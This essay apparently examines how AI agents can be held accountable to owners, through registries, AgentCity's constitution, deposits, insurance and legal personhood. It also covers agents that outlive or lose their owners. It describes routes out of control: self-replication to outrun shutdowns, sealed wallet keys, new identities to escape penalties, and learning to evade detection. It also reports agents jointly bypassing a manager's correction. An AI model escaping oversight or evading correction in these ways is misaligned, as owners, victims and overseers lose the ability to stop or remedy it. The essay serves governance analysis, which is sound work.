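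Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could report incidents, which would help where an agent runs on its owner's computer and no company can monitor it. None of the agents in the Hugging Face attack is known to have reported it, which suggests that agents would need a place to report and instructions to use it. Owners may supervise their agents less if they can always roll back a mistake, so Chan and colleagues propose making owners pay insurance premiums or part of the cost.

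Much of this is still missing in practice. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reviews Agentverse, a working platform where agents can advertise services and take payments. Agentverse has star ratings but no "Know Your Agent" check, similar to the checks banks run on new customers.

### A legal registry for agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that technical identifiers can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was valid. The paper proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which a registry would list each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company.

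Each registered agent would have a machine-readable legal document. Software would check the agent's actions in real time against the document and the law currently in force. Revocation, which the paper calls a "legal kill switch", would withdraw the agent's legal authority to act.

Since every entry must lead to an identified person or company, an agent with unclear ownership could not be registered. The paper argues that organizations should admit only registered agents, so an owner who stayed hidden would lose access to customers and suppliers. This would give owners a reason to identify themselves, but it would not reveal who owns an agent that has already caused harm.

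The architecture remains a proposal. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists open questions that include the legislation the architecture would need, the governance of the registry and empirical testing. Some legal rules will also be easier to check automatically than others. Software can tell whether an order exceeds $800, but a court usually has to decide whether someone took "reasonable care".

### AgentCity's constitution

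*AgentCity*, which Anbang Ruan and Xing Zhang of the NetX Foundation published in April 2026, bases a constitution on the link between agent and owner. Agents make the working rules, fixed software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. The rules are smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain, so people can read them even if they can't follow the agents' reasoning.

Suppose the agents' goal is to supply 100 cafés with coffee. An agent can propose a way to divide the work if it finds five sponsors. After up to three rounds of discussion, the agents rank all the proposals. The vote counts only if at least 60 percent of the agents take part. The winner is the proposal that does best in head-to-head comparisons with the others.

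Software then checks whether the plan fits the budget, whether its steps fit together, whether it respects the division of powers and whether the agents have the necessary skills. None of these checks covers harm to outsiders. A clerk agent turns the approved plan into a contract by filling in a template, and another check confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved.

Agents bid for the resulting tasks. By default, quality counts for 60 percent of a bid's score and price for 40 percent. Before anyone evaluates its work, an agent must publish a hash that commits it to a record of what it did. If an agent behaves unusually, software can freeze it until a human panel reviews the case.

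The contracts have three tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | The economy's purpose, its hard limits and the register of agents and owners | Humans |
| Meta | Procedures for making rules, doing work and judging cases | Humans, in the current design |
| Operational | Tasks, budgets, deadlines and quality standards | Agents, by vote |

The agents therefore choose what work to do but not the rules that judge them.

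In *AgentCity*, every agent has a registered human owner and a deposit at stake, and any tool or agent it creates inherits the same owner. A panel can confiscate part of the deposit, lower the agent's reputation or freeze all of an owner's agents. The accuracy of the ownership records depends on the Registrar, a clerk agent that *AgentCity* assumes is trustworthy.

The deposit deters an offense only if the part the panel would take meets Becker's condition. Ruan and Zhang also calculate that bribing enough judges would cost 67 to 80 percent of a project's value, and they call such bribery economically irrational. But a briber who could take the project's whole value would still keep 20 to 33 percent of it after paying the bribes.

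### Whether reasonable owners produce a reasonable group

Ruan and Zhang's central claim is that if each agent is accountable to its owner and most owners are reasonable, the group will do what people want. Other studies give reason to doubt this. In the Cournot market, firms that divided up the products served their owners at their customers' expense. In the off-switch game, two agents bypassed a manager when they acted together, though each would have accepted the manager's correction when acting alone.

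*AgentCity* gives each agent one vote, so a majority of reasonable owners may not have a majority of the votes. An owner with 60 agents could outvote 40 owners with one agent each if it could afford 60 deposits. The register already records who owns each agent, so votes could be counted by owner instead. This would fix the problem as long as one person cannot register under several names.

Ruan and Zhang acknowledge several of these limits. A hostile majority of owners could take over lawmaking, and an owner willing to lose money can keep misbehaving until the system catches its agent. If the judges are corrupt and most of the agents are hostile, the constitution has no further defense. The default budget is also unsustainable, since the system takes in $51,000 a month and spends $98,700 until humans adjust the settings.

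*AgentCity* proposes testing its design with 200 agents over 200 rounds and comparing it with no governance, with rules written only in prompts, and with contracts that carry no financial incentives. Halfway through, the researchers would add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 of the most reputable and declare one finished project a failure. By April 2026 they had completed only small pilot studies with five agents. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* noted in September that *AgentCity* still reported no completed evaluation, and no results seem to have appeared since.

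The planned experiment could show whether penalties reduce misconduct in the simulation, but it would not test the main premise, that a real company that loses its deposit would correct its agent. It also replaces human judges with fixed decision rules and excludes owners who deliberately give their agents harmful instructions.

The NetX Foundation also has a commercial interest in the idea. An earlier paper by Ruan, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, presents the foundation's blockchain and digital token as the infrastructure for governing agents. A marketplace could implement the same division of powers and register of owners with an ordinary database, if its members trusted whoever ran it.

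### What governments require and what they advise

Some binding laws already apply to companies that make or use agents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective can consider its ability to keep learning after sale. Neither requires each agent to carry an identifier that leads to its owner.

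The Australian report by Reid and colleagues is guidance that makes no policy recommendations, and it states that its publication does not commit the government to anything. Its three tiers show how far a company's own controls reach. If one company governs every agent, it can link each to a named owner and enforce its own rules. When companies share a framework, they need a contract that allocates liability and a common identity system. In an open environment, a company should distrust other agents by default and verify each interaction.

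The report does not examine owners who break rules they have agreed to. Such owners are one of the main reasons to trace agents to their owners, since an owner who keeps its agreements will often fix a problem once somebody points it out.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Reid and colleagues list it among reputable guidance on governing single agents, which they treat as a starting point for governing groups. Such guidance does not by itself give the café a right to sue, but it could matter in a dispute if a contract adopted it or a court used it to decide what a careful company would have done.

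### Shell companies, privacy and small developers

If a registry accepts any company, an agent can be registered to one with no money. The roaster could register its sales agent to a new company, take the café's payment and let the company fail. A marketplace could require a deposit that grows with the agent's authority. If an agent can take $5,000 in advance payments and the marketplace catches three frauds in four, a deposit above $6,667 would make a single fraud unprofitable. Insurance would tie up less money, but it deters fraud only if a bad record makes coverage more expensive or unavailable.

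These requirements favor large companies. If registration and insurance cost $500 a year, a roaster with 5,000 orders a year pays 10 cents per order, while one with 50 pays $10. Chan and colleagues add that a dominant company could refuse to recognize its competitors' identifiers, much as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp reviews to Google. Rules that make identity systems work together would help, as would lighter requirements for agents that can do little damage. For example, an agent that only compares coffee prices could post a smaller deposit than one that takes payments.

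Linking agents to owners also threatens privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked activity logs would help attackers choose valuable targets. They suggest that some checks could reveal only that a real person is responsible for the agent, while an intermediary keeps the name. This suits everyday trade, but it gives hackers and governments a strong reason to go after the intermediary. Chan and colleagues leave open who may demand a name and on what grounds.

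### Owners who never register

A dishonest owner can ignore the registry. The usual answer is for honest businesses to refuse to deal with unregistered agents, as web browsers warn users about insecure sites. This works best when an agent needs something only those businesses can provide, such as payment or access to customers, and less well if the agent can pass for a person or an ordinary program. Chan and colleagues note that a service used by both agents and other software would struggle to demand IDs only from the agents.

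Refusal also requires many businesses to adopt the same check. Chan and colleagues give a discouraging example from the internet's routing system, which lets a network claim to have a route to any address without proving it. In 2008, a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it offline worldwide. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a version that verifies these claims.

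A registry offers the least protection against agents that break in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not ask for admission, so a rule against admitting unregistered agents would not have stopped them. Registration could have helped Hugging Face find their owner only if the agents had left a genuine identifier behind.

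## Agents that nobody owns

Registration relies on somebody being responsible for the agent. Suppose the roaster is one man's business, and he dies. His sales agent controls its own funds and pays for its own computing, so it keeps taking advance payments for coffee that nobody will ship. The café may be able to recover its money from his estate. But if he alone had the keys to the agent, neither his heirs nor a court can easily switch it off.

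### How an agent loses its owner

Some people want agents to have no owner from the start. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program that its creators ran on an Ethereum test network in 2022. They wanted artificial agents to live for themselves instead of serving as tools for people. Money on a test network has no real value, so the trial did not show that such a program could cover its own costs.

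*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) gives an economic argument for making agents independent. Agents may make millions of payments of a tenth of a cent each, which is impractical when payment processors charge at least $0.30 and people have to approve each transaction. Xu concludes that agents need identities and wallets that don't depend on any human. However, the argument mainly supports automatic payments. The café could let its agent make tiny payments up to a monthly limit and still be responsible for them.

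An owner can also disappear without intending to. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes owners who die or lose their keys, and online organizations whose members stop taking part. The agent's blockchain record looks the same whether its owner has died or is only temporarily inactive.

In other cases the owner exists but nobody can find them, perhaps because they hid behind anonymous shell companies. Such an agent isn't ownerless, since somebody could still correct it, but the people it harms are in much the same position as if it were. Copying could also put agents beyond their owners' control. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Anthropic research from October 2026 and warns that models may soon be able to replicate themselves without access to a data center. An owner might then stop every copy it knew about while others kept running.

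### What keeps an ownerless agent running

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor pays the bills and can end the agent by withdrawing its access. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs, but its host can still shut it down. At the third, it can start copies on other hosts. At the fourth, it can also revise its methods when markets or platforms change.

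The agent needs money it can spend without a bank account. It can use a cryptocurrency wallet, because whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls the funds. Some chips can create a key and seal it inside, so even the person who launched the agent can't extract it. The agent can then rent computing and model access from companies that accept cryptocurrency.

An agent that nobody owns can continue only while its expected income covers its costs, which include model use, tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that running cost would have about $32 a week left for all its other expenses. However, the two figures come from different systems, and one week's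 earnings don't show that an agent could earn that much regularly.

To survive shutdowns, an agent must start copies faster than others remove them. If hosts shut down five copies a week and the agent starts six, it can last. Running out of money may not end it permanently either. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent on a blockchain stops when it can't pay, but anyone can revive it decades later by sending it funds. The revived agent would also need a model that still worked.

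### Which parts exist

| Element | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wallets that agents control | In use |
| Computing and model access for cryptocurrency | On sale |
| Keys sealed inside a chip | In use |
| Lasting income from useful work | Little evidence |
| Reliable changes to an agent's own methods | Unsolved |
| A complete, fully self-sovereign agent | None known to Qu and colleagues |
| A standard requiring every agent to have an heir | Fictional |

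Qu and colleagues consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, although they cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the result is a poor guide to what they can earn now. Qu and colleagues also argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work.

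Hu and Fangting's work is speculative design, which uses an invented object to explore a possible future. Theirs is a draft Ethereum standard dated 20 February 2035. They developed it by proposing rules and then attacking them, with language models helping on both sides. This method can reveal how a rule might fail, but not how often agents will outlive their owners. They write that a single "deployer-less agent" would make the category real, which implies they know of none yet.

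### What people still did at Spore.fun

The closest working example is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of the blockchain project Phala Network launched in 2024. Its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts. They issue digital tokens to raise money, and successful agents launch successors.

*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that an agent could have two "children" once the total value of its tokens reached a threshold, then set at 500,000. People who held the parent's tokens voted on the children's characteristics and purpose, and agents that performed badly died out. According to *Conversable Complexity* (2026), success on the platform depended on markets, online attention and contact with people and other agents rather than on a fixed test.

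Hu and Fangting summarize a field study that Hu and Helena Rong wrote about the site. The study found that some agents survived market pressure while others died out, and that agents exploited the platform's mechanics. Descendants came to behave differently from one another, and exposure to social media was enough to make their ideologies diverge. Hu co-wrote both papers, so the summary is not an independent check.

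People therefore did much of the important work. Tong built the system and its rules, token holders chose what the next generation would be like, and the agents depended on demand for their tokens. Qu and colleagues note that most such agents have only this one source of income, which a platform could cut off by changing its policy. Spore.fun is good evidence that software can hold funds and launch successors, but weak evidence that agents can support themselves without people. It provides little evidence about whether they could govern one another.

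### How a group of ownerless agents could fail

If a member of such a group causes harm, the victim has nobody to sue or ask for a correction. A court could order the late roaster's agent to stop taking customers' orders, but the agent might never read the ruling, and no person would be in contempt if the agent ignored it.

The group could also lose the ability to change its rules. Suppose 100 agents adopt AgentCity's requirement that at least 60 percent of members take part in a vote. Once 41 have run out of money and stopped, the other 59 can't pass anything, even unanimously, unless the rules remove inactive members. If the rules are smart contracts, even their authors may be unable to withdraw them. Hu and Fangting note that stopping The DAO, a smart contract, in 2016 required a disputed change to the entire network.

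A fine works only if the offender has money to take. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy of an agent keeps its own wallet. If ten copies hold 100 each and one causes a loss of 1,000, a court that seizes the offender's wallet recovers 100, while the other nine keep 900 between them. The offender could also move its money to another copy before the court acted.

Expulsion has a similar weakness, because an expelled agent can return as a copy with a new key. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests recording which agent created which, so that copies inherit a bad reputation. That helps when an agent copies itself through a system that keeps these records, but an agent trying to escape a penalty would have a reason to avoid such a system.

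Goals can also outlast their purpose. If several roasters set up agents to ration coffee during a shortage and then went out of business, the agents might still be rationing coffee years after the shortage ended. Qu and colleagues assume that an agent's main goal stays fixed while its methods change. An agent told to earn money might then discover that fraud pays better. Hu and Fangting expect the goal itself to influence the agent less as models are replaced and memories build up, until the agent does whatever keeps it funded. An absent owner can't correct either the fraud or the drift away from the original goal.

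Even a useful agent could become dangerous in this way. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* gives the example of an AI that people trust to settle disputes and that keeps running after its owner dies. Its judgments might become harmful as the world changes. By then, so many others might rely on it that shutting it down would be disruptive, as with a bank that is too big to fail.

### Why a deposit of 100 does not prevent a loss of 1,000

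Suppose an ownerless agent has posted a deposit of 100 and can cause a loss of 1,000. If the deposit is all it can lose, it has no financial reason to avoid losses beyond the first 100. A shortcut that earns 150 and destroys other people's property worth 1,000 leaves the agent 50 ahead after it forfeits the deposit. Better detection doesn't help, because the shortcut is profitable even if the agent is caught every time.

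The deposit also gives the agent too little reason to be careful. Suppose a job has a 10 percent chance of causing the loss, and a safety check costing 30 would remove that risk. The check is worthwhile overall because it prevents an expected loss of 100. But without the check, the agent expects to lose only 10 (10 percent of its deposit of 100), so skipping it saves the agent 20 on average. The deposit would have to be at least 300 for the agent to break even on the check.

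If the agent had an owner with other assets, a court could pursue the owner for the remaining 900. An ownerless agent that expects years of profitable trade may also have more to lose than its deposit, but this restrains it only if the other members would recognize it, or its copies, under a new name.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Money that victims can reach quickly | Covers losses only up to its own size |
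| Compulsory insurance | A company that can pay for large losses | The insurer must be able to judge the risk |
| Sponsor who stays liable | A person or company to sue | The sponsor may die, hide or go bankrupt |
| Expiring credentials | Loss of access if nobody renews them | Only some businesses will check them |
| Refusal of service by hosts | A way to stop the agent without its cooperation | Another host may accept it |
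| Limited legal personhood | A defendant that a court can name | The defendant may have no money |

A deposit of 1,000 would close the gap in the example, but only for one accident. If the agent cheats ten customers out of 1,000 each before anyone stops it, each can recover only 100. The deposit has to cover all the harm the agent could do before anyone detects the problem, which could make it unaffordable. Xu suggests that agents without assets could stake their reputations instead. That might deter an agent that can't change its name, but it wouldn't compensate the victims.

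Insurance ties up less money. If the agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing the loss of 1,000, the expected cost is 20 a year, and an insurer might charge 30 to cover its expenses and profit. The insurer would probably want access to the agent's logs, so that it could tie the premium to the agent's conduct, and the right to cancel the policy if that conduct changed. It would then be doing part of an owner's job. Canceling the policy would matter only if hosts and customers refused to deal with uninsured agents.

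A permanent sponsor is a more direct solution, but somebody has to replace a sponsor who dies. In Hu and Fangting's fictional standard, every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir doesn't claim the agent, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat this rule. A thief could forge proof that an owner had died and take over their agents. Somebody with a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the profits. An heir could have a motive to arrange the owner's murder. An agent could also hire people to pass identity checks for it, invent a human owner and, in effect, inherit itself. These problems come partly from trying to automate inheritance on a blockchain. Ordinary courts handle forged wills and disputed deaths, though far more slowly than an agent trades. An heir might also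 refuse an agent that came with large liabilities.

If an agent's credentials expire unless a sponsor renews them, nobody has to prove that its owner has died. In the roaster's case, nobody would renew the agent's permission to take payments after the owner's death, and customers that checked would stop paying it within days. Expiring credentials are probably the easiest protection against agents that lose their owners by accident. They do much less to stop someone who deliberately builds an agent to deal with businesses that don't check.

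The companies that provide computing, models and payments may be the best available point of control over agents that nobody owns. Websites can stop listing an agent, and the issuers of some digital currencies can freeze its funds. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* adds that only a few identifiable companies can afford to train leading models, so they could refuse service to agents without valid credentials. An agent could still switch to a model that anyone can download and run. Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out. Making them rarer would still help a great deal, especially if hosts share warnings and remove copies faster than an agent can start new ones.

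### Personhood as a bundle of duties

Legal personhood would let a court proceed against the agent itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that this doesn't require deciding whether the agent is conscious or deserves human rights. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. For example, a legislature could make an agent subject to contracts and penalties without giving it a vote.

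The law already treats some nonhuman things as legal parties for practical reasons. Under maritime law, a court can "arrest" a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If the owner doesn't appear and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to compensate the victim. New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River in 2017, partly to reconcile Māori and state law, without claiming that the river was conscious. Leibo and colleagues propose that courts could similarly seize an ownerless agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

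Leibo and colleagues consider an alternative to personhood, making a human or company responsible for every agent, and find it insufficient, partly because it fails when no owner can be found. With personhood, a victim could sue the agent itself, and a judgment against the agent would give other businesses a clear signal to stop dealing with it. Leibo and colleagues compare this exclusion to medieval outlawry, in which an offender lost the protection of the law. Agents that continued to serve an outlaw could face penalties too.

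The comparison with ships is only partly convincing. A ship is valuable, hard to hide and impossible to copy, so arresting one secures a substantial asset and often brings its owner to court. An agent may have an empty wallet, a sealed key and copies elsewhere. Legal personhood would make it easier to win a judgment against the agent, but a court would still need a deposit, an insurer or a cooperative host to collect anything.

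### Who might hide behind an artificial person

Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood could shield people who profit from an agent's harmful conduct. Suppose a developer launches an agent that keeps 100 for expenses and sends all its other earnings to the developer. The agent sends 5,000 over a year, then causes someone a loss of 1,000. If the agent alone is liable, the victim recovers 100 and the developer keeps 5,000.

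In one precedent that Leibo and colleagues cite, Roman slave owners could give an enslaved person a separate fund for doing business, and the owner's liability stopped at the value of the fund. A modern version could guarantee some money for claims, but with the same limit it would also protect the owner from larger ones.

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that machines are tools, not persons. He argued that granting them rights or legal personality risks obscuring human responsibility and could leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". He also called for independent oversight, clear mechanisms of responsibility and suitable remedies.

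His objection is strongest where somebody launched the agent recently or still profits from it, and such cases may be common. Qu and colleagues expect early self-sovereign agents to share their income with their developers, because developers have more reason to build agents that pay them. The objection is weaker once the owner is dead and nobody receives the profits. There is then little human responsibility to obscure, and the victim is already dealing with an agent that has no identifiable person behind it.

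Personhood could add to human liability without replacing it. Qu and colleagues favor letting courts freeze or seize an agent's funds. They would also keep anyone who materially enabled or benefited from the agent liable, especially if they left out required safeguards. In the example, the victim could take the agent's 100 and claim the remaining 900 from the developer.

A law that treated an agent as a legal person only when no human could be found would reward owners for disappearing. To prevent this, the penalty for hiding would have to exceed what an owner could save by hiding. Even that would not deter an owner who was confident of staying anonymous.

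### Whether ownerless agents could hold one another to account

Ownerless agents could handle several parts of accountability themselves. They could sign their actions, keep a public record and have a model judge disputes. Smart contracts could hold payments until the work is done, as Xu proposes. The group could also punish an offender by taking its deposit or refusing to trade with it.

Identity would be harder to establish without people, since one agent can have many keys. The group could require each newcomer to find an established member willing to supervise it and share its penalties, similar to an approach Leibo and colleagues describe. New identities would then be harder to obtain, unless the supervisors were copies of the newcomer.

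A consequence also has to reach someone able to change the behavior. In principle, the agent itself could do this. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that tracks its profits, failures and bans, tests changes to its own methods and keeps those that work. Such an agent might respond to a penalty by becoming honest, or it might just as easily learn to avoid detection. If an agent couldn't change, penalties could still drive it out of business and leave more room for other agents. The survivors would be those that lost least to penalties, whether through honesty or better concealment.

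The group would have even less reason to protect outsiders. Suppose its members enforce every contract among themselves but flood a port's booking system with requests. The port has no contract with them, no vote on their rules and no deposit to claim. It can block their requests or persuade their hosts to cut them off, but no member has a duty to answer its complaint.
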